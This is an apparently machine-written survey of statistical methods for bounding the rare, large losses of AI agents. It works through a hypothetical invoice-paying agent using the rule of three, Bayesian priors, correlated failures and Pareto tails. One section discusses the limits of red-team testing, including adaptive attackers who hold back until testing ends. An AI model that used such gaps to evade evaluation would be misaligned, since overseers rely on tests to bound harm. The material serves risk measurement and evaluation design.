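# Assessing tail risk for AI agents with short deployment track records

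## Tail risk, track records and rating periods

Assessing tail risk for an AI agent means estimating how likely its rare, very large losses are and how large they could be. Businesses need this estimate when they approve an agent for use, rating bodies when they grade one, and insurers when they set a premium. They usually need it within weeks or months of the agent's deployment, but the losses may occur only once in several years of operation or once in several million tasks. Most of the difficulty in assessing tail risk comes from this mismatch.

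An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. A system that reads a supplier's invoice and sends the money is an agent, but a chatbot that drafts a letter to the supplier is not. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for agents, lists placing orders, moving funds and modifying software as typical actions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, has a class for agents that execute purchasing, payments and claims. It rates this class as medium risk, which it says is arguably the lowest rating any customer-facing agent of this kind should get.

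An agent's track record is the logged history of what it did in real use, for how long, and with what failures. Exposure is the amount of activity in which a failure could occur, counted in actions, tasks or days. The unit matters because an agent that handled ten times as many tasks this month as last had ten times as many chances to fail in the same number of days. For this reason, Trout and colleagues want premiums to depend on a customer's volume of AI use as well as its revenue or headcount. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as two per million payments. Severity is the size of the loss when a failure occurs, and tail risk is the chance and size of rare losses far larger than the usual ones.

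Failure rate and severity can move in opposite directions. Based on public data, Trout and colleagues think that incidents per unit of AI use fell between 2023 and 2025 while the largest losses grew. Their examples range from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 to a lawsuit over false statements in Google's AI search that allegedly cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Both systems only produced text, and the lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, so the claim about growing losses is better treated as a warning about agents than as a measurement of their risk.

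### Summarising a distribution of losses

Because severity varies so much, a single average describes an agent's risk poorly. For example, if the coming year could go 100 equally likely ways, an agent might cause no loss in 90 of them, a $10,000 loss in five, a $100,000 loss in four, and a $5 million loss in one. The average loss would be $54,500, an amount that doesn't occur in any of the 100 outcomes.

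A quantile is the loss that a stated share of outcomes does not exceed. The 95% quantile here, called value-at-risk in finance, is $10,000, because 95 of the 100 years end with a loss of $10,000 or less. Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss beyond that point. At the 95% level it is $1.08 million, the average of the five worst years: four losses of $100,000 and one of $5 million.

If the worst year costs $50 million instead of $5 million, the quantile stays at $10,000, since it only marks where the tail begins, but conditional value-at-risk rises to $10.08 million. This sensitivity to extreme losses is useful, but it is also a weakness in practice, because the figure depends on the few outcomes that a short record is least likely to contain. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a method for judging proposed changes to an agent from its logs, uses conditional value-at-risk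 as one of three summaries, alongside the probability of harm and the mean cost. It applies the measure to tokens, the units of text that a model processes, but the arithmetic is the same for money.

### Task length and rating period

Writers on agents use "short-horizon" and "long-horizon" in two unrelated senses. Often they mean task length, measured in steps or in the time a skilled person would need. When Trout and colleagues write that the horizon of coding agents doubles roughly every four months, they mean the length of the tasks that agents can finish without help. An underwriter is more likely to mean the rating period, the future span that a risk estimate or rating is meant to cover, such as 30 days or a policy year.

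An agent can be safe on short tasks and still risky over a year. The link is a formula that *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses for harmful actions. Let *h* be the hazard, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. The chance of at least one failure in *T* steps is then

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

and the *T* steps can belong to one task or to a thousand. Suppose *h* is 1 in 10 million. A ten-step task goes wrong about once in a million attempts, which most people would call safe. But an agent that does 1,000 such tasks a day takes 3.65 million steps in a year, and its chance of at least one failure in that year is about 31%. Compare an agent with the same hazard that does a single 5,000-step task each month. Each of its tasks is about 500 times as likely to fail as a ten-step task, yet it takes only 60,000 steps a year,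 and its yearly chance of failure is about 0.6%. Anyone who judged the two by task length alone would rank them the wrong way round for an annual policy.

The formula assumes that the hazard stays constant and that steps fail independently, but neither is guaranteed. An early mistake can make later ones more likely, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* warns that past data on *h* are thin and unstable, partly because attackers work to make any historical estimate obsolete. The paper estimates expected harm by multiplying the probability by severity and by a "blast radius", meaning how widely the damage spreads.

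### The payment agent

A hypothetical agent pays a company's suppliers. It reads each invoice, matches it to an order and sends the money without a human approving the payment. It has made 1,000 payments a day for 90 days, so its track record is 90,000 payments, with no recorded loss. Some losses may have gone unrecorded, because a duplicate payment may come to light only when an auditor or an honest supplier notices it.

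A failure here is a payment that causes a loss, such as one sent to the wrong account or made against a forged invoice. If each payment fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* payments is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 30-day month has 30,000 payments and a year has 365,000.

| Failure rate per payment | Expected failures in a year | Chance of at least one in 30 days | Chance of at least one in a year |
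|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.04 | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.37 | 3% | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.65 | 26% | 97% |

At one failure per million payments, a manager who approves the agent for another month accepts a 3% chance of a failure. An insurer who writes a one-year policy on the same agent at that rate accepts a chance of nearly one in three. The chance grows almost in proportion to the number of payments while it is small, then levels off as it approaches certainty. Ninety days without a failure would be unsurprising at any of these three rates, although such a record does limit how high the rate can plausibly be.

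The table ignores severity, so a $400 invoice paid twice counts the same as a $2 million transfer to a fraudster. It also treats payments as independent, but failures often share a cause. For example, a single corrupted supplier record could misdirect every payment to that supplier for a week. At the same average failure rate, such clustering makes a year with any failures less likely than the table implies, but makes the years that do have failures much worse.

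### Why agents' records are short

All these figures also hold only if the agent stays the same. An agent consists of a language model, a prompt (standing instructions sent to the model with each request), a set of tools, and permissions to use them. Operators and vendors change all of these parts, so the time since an agent was first deployed overstates the current system's track record.

The leading AI model changes often. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, counted 17 models that led its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. The count includes changes of lead within the margin of error, and operators do not have to switch each time the lead changes. But vendors' schedules show a similar pace. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists earliest retirement dates that fall a year after release, which imply that the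 company released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026, 42 to 70 days apart.

Even an operator who declines every upgrade must eventually change models, because providers withdraw old ones. Anthropic keeps the Claude Opus and Sonnet models it released in 2025 available for about 12 to 14 months, and promises at least 60 days' notice before it withdraws a public model. OpenAI set the shutdown of GPT-5 for 11 December 2026, about 16 months after release. It normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. If an agent's model has been on the market for three months when the agent is rated, and lasts no longer than those Claude models, it will be withdrawn before a one-year rating expires.

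Prompts and tools change even more often, at least in the agents that programmers use. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents and captured the first request that each release sent to its model. In 29% of the steps from one release to the next, an instruction or a tool definition had changed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had 494 releases in about 18 months, nearly one a day. Most of the changes were small, and for each agent five to ten releases account for half of the edited text. Among the larger changes, one Claude Code release replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool and the next release restored them a day later, so a log covering that week mixes records from two rather different systems.

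Release notes are a poor guide to which changes bear on risk. Paixão and colleagues matched revisions in the four open-source agents with the developers' own explanations. They found stated reasons for 24 sets of changes that affected the text on permissions and hard-to-reverse operations. Developers cited safety for two of the 24. Customers then add their own instructions. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of the files in which software teams write standing instructions for coding agents, found that 92 of 100 sampled later edits changed the substance of the instructions, and that edits tended to come days apart.

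Changes the operator did not make are the hardest to allow for. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that, according to builders of software-engineering agents, a provider's model update can improve or degrade the whole system even when the team has not changed its own code, prompts or tools. Fixing the model name does not prevent this, because the provider can change what it serves under that name. Under a formal condition set out by Zhao and colleagues, logs of the current agent support conclusions about a modified one only if everything outside the declared modification remains as it was when the agent produced the logs.

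An agent's track record can be much longer than the time its current version has been in service. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, reconstructed the changes to Zara, an agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between 26 March and 31 August 2026, they found 27 dated groups of code changes and three deployments that altered the agent's behaviour in production, the last on 29 July. At the end of August, Zara had a track record of 158 days, but its current version had been in service for only 33 of them.

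Reliability, as scored by human reviewers, also changed between deployments. Zhang and Esposito treat it as a quantity that drifts, so the variance of a forecast starts at *P*₀ and grows by *q* each week. An evaluation is stale once that variance reaches *D*², where *D* is the largest change they saw at a deployment. This takes (*D*² − *P*₀)/*q* weeks. They estimate about five weeks, but call the figure imprecise because it rests on a few sudden shifts in one agent. It also concerns interview quality, where there were a few critical failures per hundred sessions. The chance of a one-in-a-million loss could change without affecting such a score.

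Suppose the company replaced the payment agent's model on day 60. The record still covers 90 days and 90,000 payments, but the current system made only 30,000 of them. How much the other 60,000 should count depends on how closely the new version resembles the old one. Forecasting the next 30 days requires assuming only that nobody changes the agent much in that month. A forecast for the next year covers about twelve times the exposure and, at the pace of model releases described above, probably involves a system that does not exist yet.

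### The kinds of evidence

Very little of the evidence on tail losses from AI agents is direct. Statistical methods can use a count of payments made without failure to set an upper limit on the failure rate, and use past losses to guess at larger ones. Experiments measure how failure rates rise with task length, or provoke failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. Logs record what agents do in service, incident reports describe some of the cases that went wrong, and early risk estimates for older technologies can be checked against later experience. Raters and insurers already use this evidence to make decisions. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to price insurance for agents' actions, notes, though, that no systematic claims history exists yet. It therefore uses loss records from fields such as cyber insurance to estimate how much a failure might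 cost, but not how often agents fail.

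## What a record without failures shows about the failure rate

The payment agent's 90,000 payments without a recorded loss fit a low failure rate much better than a high one. At one failure per million payments, an agent would have a 91% chance of producing the same record. At one failure per 10,000 payments, it would average about nine failures in 90 days, and its chance of having none would be about 1 in 8,000.

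### The rule of three

To turn this into a limit, look for the failure rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely. If each payment fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *N* payments without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996, or about 3. The result is a 95% upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate that the data do not rule out at that confidence level. For the payment agent, the bound is 3/90,000, or one failure per 30,000 payments.

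This is known as the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, but only for samples of more than 30. The exact formula is better for smaller samples. After ten trials without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 26%, while the rule of three gives 30%.

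An agent whose true failure rate is above the bound would produce a clean record of this length less than 5% of the time. The 95% therefore describes the method, not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound. The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate.

Some researchers report a two-sided interval instead, which leaves 2.5% at each end and raises the numerator from 3.0 to about 3.7. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by agents in tasks such as correcting the price in a contract, reports such an interval even when no run caused damage. The upper limit on the damage rate is 36.9% after eight clean runs and 20.6% after 16.

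The same reasoning covers a record with a few failures. When each of many payments has a small chance of failing, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution. For a record with one failure, the bound is the expected count λ at which one failure or none would be only 5% likely. Solving e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.05 gives a numerator of 4.74. The numerators for two and three failures are 6.30 and 7.75. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing control software whose vendor keeps the code secret. It uses an exact version of this bound, the Clopper-Pearson bound, which also works for small samples.

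| Failures in 90,000 payments | Numerator | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bound on expected failures, next 30 days | Bound on expected failures, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1 in 30,000 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1 in 19,000 | 1.6 | 19 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 1 in 14,300 | 2.1 | 26 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 1 in 11,600 | 2.6 | 31 |

A first failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate by 58%, so an agent with one recorded failure may be no riskier than an agent with none. The cause of the failure and the damage it did may matter more than the change in the bound.

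*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule gives too pessimistic a result when several bounds are added together. Suppose the company tracks wrong accounts, forged invoices and duplicate payments separately, and finds none. Each type has a bound of 3/90,000, and the three bounds add up to 9/90,000. But the log contains no failures of any type, so 3/90,000 is a valid bound for all three combined.

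### From past days to future days

If the agent handles the same number of payments every day, the bound can be calculated from the number of days alone. After *T* days without a failure, the upper bound on the expected number of failures in the next *H* days is 3*H*/*T*. For the payment agent, this is one failure in the next 30 days and about 12 in the next year. The agent may well do much better, but its record does not rule these numbers out.

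A manager may care more about the chance of any failure at all. The corresponding upper bound is 1 − e^(−3*H*/*T*), which is 63% for the next 30 days and over 99.99% for the next year. The record is therefore compatible with a failure being almost certain within the next year.

Getting that chance down to 5%, still with 95% confidence, requires 3*H*/*T* to be no more than about 0.051, so the clean record has to be about 58 times as long as the period ahead. Covering the next 30 days takes nearly five years of clean operation, and covering a one-year policy takes 58 years. A clean record of 90 days covers only the next day and a half.

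The required record is long partly because the standard demands both high confidence and a low chance of failure. At 50% confidence instead of 95%, the record must be about 14 times as long as the period ahead, so a little over a year without failures would be enough for the next 30 days. A forecast for a full year would still require about 14 years without failures, and no company is likely to keep the same agent in service that long.

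### The chance of surviving the next period

A confidence bound gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible. Someone deciding whether to keep the agent running may prefer a single probability that it will run for the next month without failing, which requires a Bayesian calculation. The calculation starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the data came in, and updates it using the data.

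Suppose the prior is flat, so that every rate λ, in failures per day, is equally plausible at the start. A clean record of *T* days has probability e^(−λ*T*), so after the record the plausibility of each rate is proportional to that number. The chance of surviving *H* more days at rate λ is e^(−λ*H*). Averaging this over all the rates, weighted by their plausibility, gives

*T*/(*T* + *H*)

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives this formula for software that has run without failing. It gives the payment agent a 75% chance of running without a failure for the next 30 days and a 20% chance for the next year. It also gives any system with no recorded failures a chance of exactly one half of running for the same length of time again without one.

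These figures are less alarming than the confidence bounds because they average over all plausible rates instead of using the worst rate not ruled out. But they depend on the prior. Another common prior for someone who claims no prior knowledge weights each rate λ by 1/√λ. The chance of survival is then the square root of the earlier formula, or 87% for the month and 44% for the year, which are about 12 and 25 percentage points higher than before. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results in this way, and recommends informative priors, which build in what is known about similar systems.

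### Software that must almost never fail

Software engineers ran into these limits decades ago. Civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft at that rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But it is hard to demonstrate that a system meets this requirement. Starting from a flat prior, we would have to observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to give the system an even chance of running another billion hours without one.

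In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) did a similar calculation at NASA for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and testers of such expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten copies.

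Both papers look for ways around the problem. One is to keep testing and repair each fault as it appears. Littlewood and Strigini show data from a command-and-control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so the faults that remain are those that rarely cause failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure.

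Another idea is to have independent teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are hard for everyone. An operator who adds a second AI model to check the payment agent's work faces the same problem, because the second model may fail on the same invoices as the first.

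A developer's past successes do not help much either. If a developer's method has met the target on all *n* earlier products, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will do so again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance that the next product falls short is still 1 in 12. They concluded that nobody had a way to validate such extreme reliability in complex software. Butler and Finelli see a choice between lowering the requirement and giving up on measuring it by experiment. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the people who wrote IEC 61508, an international safety standard, later accepted that testing can hardly demonstrate reliability at these levels.

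These conclusions only partly apply to AI agents, because most agents do not have to be as reliable as flight controls. An agent that makes 1,000 payments a day and fails once per million payments would fail about once every 2.7 years, or about four times per 100,000 hours. Butler and Finelli class this as moderate reliability. To bound the failure rate at that level, the company needs three million payments without a failure, which would take one agent more than eight years. That is far too long to wait, but running three million test cases may be feasible.

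Butler and Finelli calculated that software receiving one input a day could be tested to their standard in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second, because each test would cover a day of operation. They did not think this approach would help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. It could help with an agent that makes a few large decisions a day, provided that the test cases resemble real ones and someone can check the results. Analysts of driverless cars used similar arithmetic to work out how many miles of driving would be needed to support a safety claim.

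### Clean results in red-team tests

AI developers run red-team tests, in which evaluators deliberately try to get a model to do something harmful, often with a fixed suite of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight public suites and calculated what they would show at assumed rates of harm. If a model responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 prompts, there is a 73.1% chance that none of the 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT suite will produce a harmful response. Reducing that chance to 5% takes nearly 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight suites had 2,100.

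Most of the suites are large enough to detect more frequent harms. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, a suite of 299 prompts has about a 5% chance of producing no failures, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. A clean result is therefore useful evidence against common failures, though it does little to rule out rare ones.

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs, using the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two candidate failure rates. For example, a regulator might think an unsafe deployment would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and start with even odds between some failure rate and half that rate. That regulator would need a clean result that shifts the odds by a factor of 100 toward the lower rate. This takes 915 trials when the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, and 92,097 trials when they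 are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000.

The payment agent's record falls just short of the larger number. It would shift the odds between those last two rates by a factor of about 90, but would shift the odds between one failure per million payments and one per two million by less than 5%. Someone worried about a one-in-a-million loss should hold almost the same view of that risk after the 90 days as before.

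A failure rate can be estimated only if the evaluator states how many trials there were and what counted as a trial. Kaur cites the model card, a published summary of tests, for Anthropic's Claude 2. It reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Four cases in 328 prompts gives an interval of about 0.3% to 3.1% for the harm rate per prompt. The rate per response is closer to what users experience, but it cannot be calculated because the card does not give the number of harmful responses. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate.

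*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) found similar gaps in an audit that looked for one zero or near-zero result from each of eight developers. Three of the selected results came with both a count and a unit. OpenAI reported no successes in ten runs of one task, Anthropic reported none on four reverse-engineering challenges, and Google DeepMind reported none on 13 hacking challenges. The selected claims from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had no denominator, and Singh found no qualifying document from Mistral.

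If each of these were an independent trial, the three counts would give upper bounds of 26%, 53% and 21% on the failure rate. Singh cautions against reading the counts that way, because a challenge attempted many times is a different unit from a single run. The selected documents all date from 2025, and the developers may give denominators elsewhere, so the audit does not show how common the omission is. It does show that the failure rate could still be high even when a document reports zero failures and gives the denominator.

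### Correlated failures and effective sample size

The rule of three assumes the trials are independent. GS and colleagues make their trials independent by resetting the simulator to a fresh random state before every run. An operator cannot do that with an agent in service, where payments to the same supplier tend to succeed or fail together. The 90,000 payments therefore provide less information than 90,000 independent ones would.

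Pooling records from several customers produces a longer record quickly. Suppose 1,000 companies each run a copy of the payment agent for a month and none fails. If the copies were independent, the bound on the chance that a copy fails in a month would be 3/1,000, or 0.3%. But they all use the same model, so one unusual invoice format could cause many of them to fail.

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones in hand. For *n* observations with an average correlation *r* between any two, it is

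*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.01, the effective sample size is 1,000/10.99, or about 91. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 3.2%. Adding more customers hardly helps, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 100 here.

Even a correlation of 0.01 between copies' failures matters when failures are rare. At that correlation, if each copy has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given month, then when one copy fails, any other copy has about a 1.1% chance of failing in the same month, eleven times the usual figure.

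Kaur points out that the formula is only an approximation when the count is zero, and recommends the beta-binomial model for such cases. In that model, the copies share a failure rate that itself varies at random. With the same correlation, it gives a bound of about 1.3%, which is lower than 3.2% but still four times the figure for independent copies. The size of the correction depends on the model as well as on *r*, and a month without failures contains almost no information about *r*.

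Pooling records across agents helps least with failures that hit every copy at once. If the provider ships a faulty model update, all 1,000 agents may start to misread invoices on the same day. For such failures, a month at 1,000 companies is still only one month of observation. The upper bound on the number of these events in the next year is about 36, the same as for a single agent with 30 clean days.

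### Changing conditions and attackers

The bound also assumes that the failure rate stays constant. Butler and Finelli note that if the rate varies over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing. If the company replaced the payment agent's model on day 60 and counts only the 30 days since, the bound on expected failures triples, to three in the next 30 days and about 36 in the next year. The company may also have to exclude payments that a person approved before they were sent, since those don't show what the agent would have done alone.

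The agent's work can change even if the agent stays the same. A record from April to June contains no year-end invoices, so it gives no direct evidence about failures that only those invoices would trigger. Next month's invoices will probably resemble last month's, but a full year will include other seasons, new suppliers and new types of contract that the agent has not yet handled. This is a reason, separate from the arithmetic of 3*H*/*T*, to trust the monthly figure more than the yearly one.

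Some failures may also have gone undetected. If only half of all misdirected payments are discovered within the 90 days, a log with no losses supports a bound of one failure per 15,000 payments instead of one per 30,000.

The hardest assumption to defend is that nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure. Fraudsters look for an invoice that works and then send more like it, so the failure rate depends on their skill and effort as well as on the agent. If none of the 90,000 invoices was a competent forgery, the record places no limit on how often competent forgeries would succeed. Kaur proves more generally that a clean result on one set of inputs gives no upper bound on the failure rate for a different set, unless something is known about how the two are related. Singh shows that no finite test can rule out an attacker who holds back until the testing is over.

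Red-team tests address this by including attacks, but counting them is difficult. Kaur argues that an expert who tries 100 prompts, adjusting each one in light of the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed. A company that hires a team to spend a week trying to defraud its payment agent, and sees every attempt fail, therefore has one trial without a failure, for which the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. A single failed campaign can still be stronger evidence than thousands of routine payments if the same team usually succeeds against agents known to be vulnerable and rarely succeeds against sound ones.

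## How many losses it takes to estimate the largest ones

At 95% confidence, the payment agent's expected number of failures in the next year is at most about 12, but its record puts no limit on their cost. The expected loss for the year is the expected number of failures multiplied by the average loss per failure. That average can't be estimated from a log without failures, and even a log with many failures can give a poor estimate if a few very large losses make up much of the total.

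### The Pareto tail

A loss distribution of this kind has a heavy tail. The most common model for it is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss *X* exceeds *x* is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*θ*/*x*)^*a*

where *θ* is the smallest possible loss. The exponent *a* is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. With *a* = 1.2, a loss above $200,000 is 2.3 times as rare as one above $100,000, and a loss above $20 million is also only 2.3 times as rare as one above $10 million. Under a normal distribution, the chances would fall much faster as the amounts grew.

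When *a* is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so the usual formulas for the error of an average do not apply. When *a* is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too, so the average of the recorded losses tends to keep rising as more losses come in. The table shows some values for a smallest loss of $10,000.

| Tail index *a* | Average loss | Share of expected loss from the largest 1% of losses | Loss that 1 failure in 1,000 exceeds |
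|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $15,000 | 5% | $100,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | 10% | $316,000 |
| 1.5 | $30,000 | 22% | $1 million |
| 1.2 | $60,000 | 46% | $3.2 million |
| 0.9 | infinite | not defined | $21.5 million |

With *a* = 1.2, half of all losses are below $17,800, but the average is $60,000. The largest 1% of losses, those above $464,000, account for 46% of the expected loss. A sample of 100 losses has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and samples without them average about $32,500, roughly half the true figure. About one sample in 20 contains a loss above $5.5 million, which alone adds at least $55,000 to the sample average. Overall, though, about five samples in six underestimate the true mean.

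Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, defend models with an infinite mean because they often fit the data better than the alternatives do, even though no loss can exceed all the money in the world. They collect estimates of the tail index from many fields, including several for losses that an agent might plausibly cause. Operational losses at banks had indices between 0.7 and 1.2 across eight business lines, six of them below 1. Cyber losses had indices of 0.6 to 0.7, and frauds detected in companies had an index of 0.65.

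These figures may be too pessimistic for a single operator. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) reports evidence that losses at individual banks have a finite mean and an infinite variance, whereas the mean may be infinite when researchers pool data from many banks. There is hardly any loss data to fit for AI agents. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions related to AI, and found no published record of how claims had developed for any product that explicitly covers AI.

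### Estimating the tail index

Small losses reveal little about how large the biggest ones can be. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, therefore works mainly with the largest observations. In peaks-over-threshold estimation, an analyst chooses a high threshold *u*, sets aside all losses below it, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which the remaining losses exceed it:

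P(*X* − *u* > *y*, given *X* > *u*) = (1 + *ξy*/*β*)^(−1/*ξ*)

Here *β* sets the scale and *ξ* the shape. If *ξ* is positive, the tail index is 1/*ξ*. The generalised Pareto distribution is justified by a theorem of Balkema, de Haan and Pickands, which shows that it is the only stable shape the excesses can settle into as the threshold rises. Multiplying the probability from this distribution by the share of losses above *u* gives the chance of a loss larger than any seen so far. For example, if 5% of losses exceed $200,000, *ξ* is 0.8 and *β* is $160,000, then about one loss in 2,700 will exceed $10 million.

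The Hill estimator is a simpler way to estimate the tail index, *a*. It takes the *k* largest losses, divides each by the smallest of them, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The estimate of *a* is the reciprocal of that average. Chen and Wang suggest setting *k* at roughly 1% to 5% of the sample and looking for a range of *k* over which the estimate barely changes. For the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, the top 5% of cases gave an index of about 0.85. But some datasets have no such range. The estimator is also sensitive to dependence between successive losses, which is likely when the losses come from agents' failures.

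Even when the method works well, it needs many large losses. The relative standard error of the Hill estimator is about 1/√*k*, or 20% with 25 tail losses. If the true index is 1.2, the 95% interval runs from about 0.73 to 1.67, which includes values at which the average loss is infinite. Distinguishing an index of 1.2 from an index of 1 takes about 140 tail losses. If these are the top 5%, the full record must contain about 2,800 losses. At one failure per 100,000 payments, the payment agent would need more than 750 years to produce them.

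A modest error in the index becomes a large error in the estimated loss, because a loss that is *m* times rarer is *m*^(1/*a*) times larger. If one failure in ten costs more than $100,000, the loss exceeded by one failure in 10,000 is 1,000 times rarer. It is therefore about 316 times larger, or $31.6 million, if *a* = 1.2, and 100 times larger, or $10 million, if *a* = 1.5. At the two ends of the interval from 25 tail losses, it would be about $6 million and $1.3 billion.

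*Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) derives a related limit for conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst outcomes. If all we know about a Pareto distribution's index is that the mean is finite, *N* observations are generally too few to estimate this average for outcomes with a probability below some constant divided by *N*. A hundred losses might be enough to estimate the average for the worst tenth of losses, but hardly for the worst ten-thousandth.

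The payment agent has no recorded losses, so its operator has to estimate the tail from other sources. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes starting from the known failures of a comparable system without AI. The analyst then adds a small probability *ε* of an extreme failure, drawn from a generalised Pareto distribution with shape parameter *ξ*. Experts choose *ε* and *ξ* and revise them as data arrive. This makes the assumptions explicit, but the estimate for the largest losses depends almost entirely on these two numbers.

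### How slowly the average settles

Estimating an average loss takes less data than estimating an extreme one, but it still takes a lot when the tail is heavy. For normally distributed quantities, a hundred times as much data reduces the typical error of a sample average by a factor of ten. For Pareto losses with *a* between 1 and 2, the error shrinks only in proportion to *n*^(1/*a* − 1), where *n* is the number of losses. With *a* = 1.2, a hundred times as much data reduces the error by a factor of 2.2. In the example with a $60,000 mean, the average of 100 losses is off by about $36,000 on average, and the average of 10,000 losses is off by about $17,000.

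Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, uses this slowdown to measure how heavy-tailed a distribution is. His measure, κ, is defined so that the mean absolute error of a sum of *n* observations grows as *n*^(1/(2 − κ)). For a normal distribution κ is 0, and the closer κ gets to 1, the less averaging more observations reduces the error. Taleb considers the normal approximation highly unreliable once κ exceeds 0.15. For Pareto losses with *a* = 1.25, he finds a κ of about 0.79 over the first 30 observations.

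Taleb then estimates how many observations it takes to make an average as stable as that of 30 normal observations. He gives 543 for a Pareto distribution with *a* = 3, and over a billion more than in the normal case for *a* = 1.14, which he associates with the popular "80/20" rule. Both figures are too high because they come from a rough approximation. With *a* = 3 the variance is finite, and the ordinary square-root rule shows that 114 observations must be enough. Calculated directly from Taleb's definition, the numbers needed are about 60 for *a* = 3 and about 1.6 million for *a* = 1.14. His main point still holds, since with *a* = 1.2, matching 30 normal observations takes about 48,000 losses, far more than the operator of one agent is ever likely to record.

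### Banks and the 1-in-1,000-year loss

Banks have tried to estimate very rare losses from short records. Basel II, a set of international banking rules, required them to hold capital against operational risk, which covers losses from external events or from failures of processes, people or systems. A bank that used its own model had to estimate the annual loss it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding. It needed at least five years of its own loss data, or three years when it first adopted the approach.

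The annual total is harder to estimate than a single loss, but the single-loss approximation provides a shortcut, which *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* credits to Böcker and Klüppelberg. When losses have a heavy tail, an extremely bad year is usually bad because of one enormous loss. A bank with ten losses a year has about 10,000 losses in 1,000 years. Its 1-in-1,000-year total is therefore roughly the size of loss that only one loss in 10,000 exceeds. In general, the quantile of the annual total at level *q* is close to the quantile of a single loss at level

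1 − (1 − *q*)/E[*N*]

where E[*N*] is the expected number of losses in a year.

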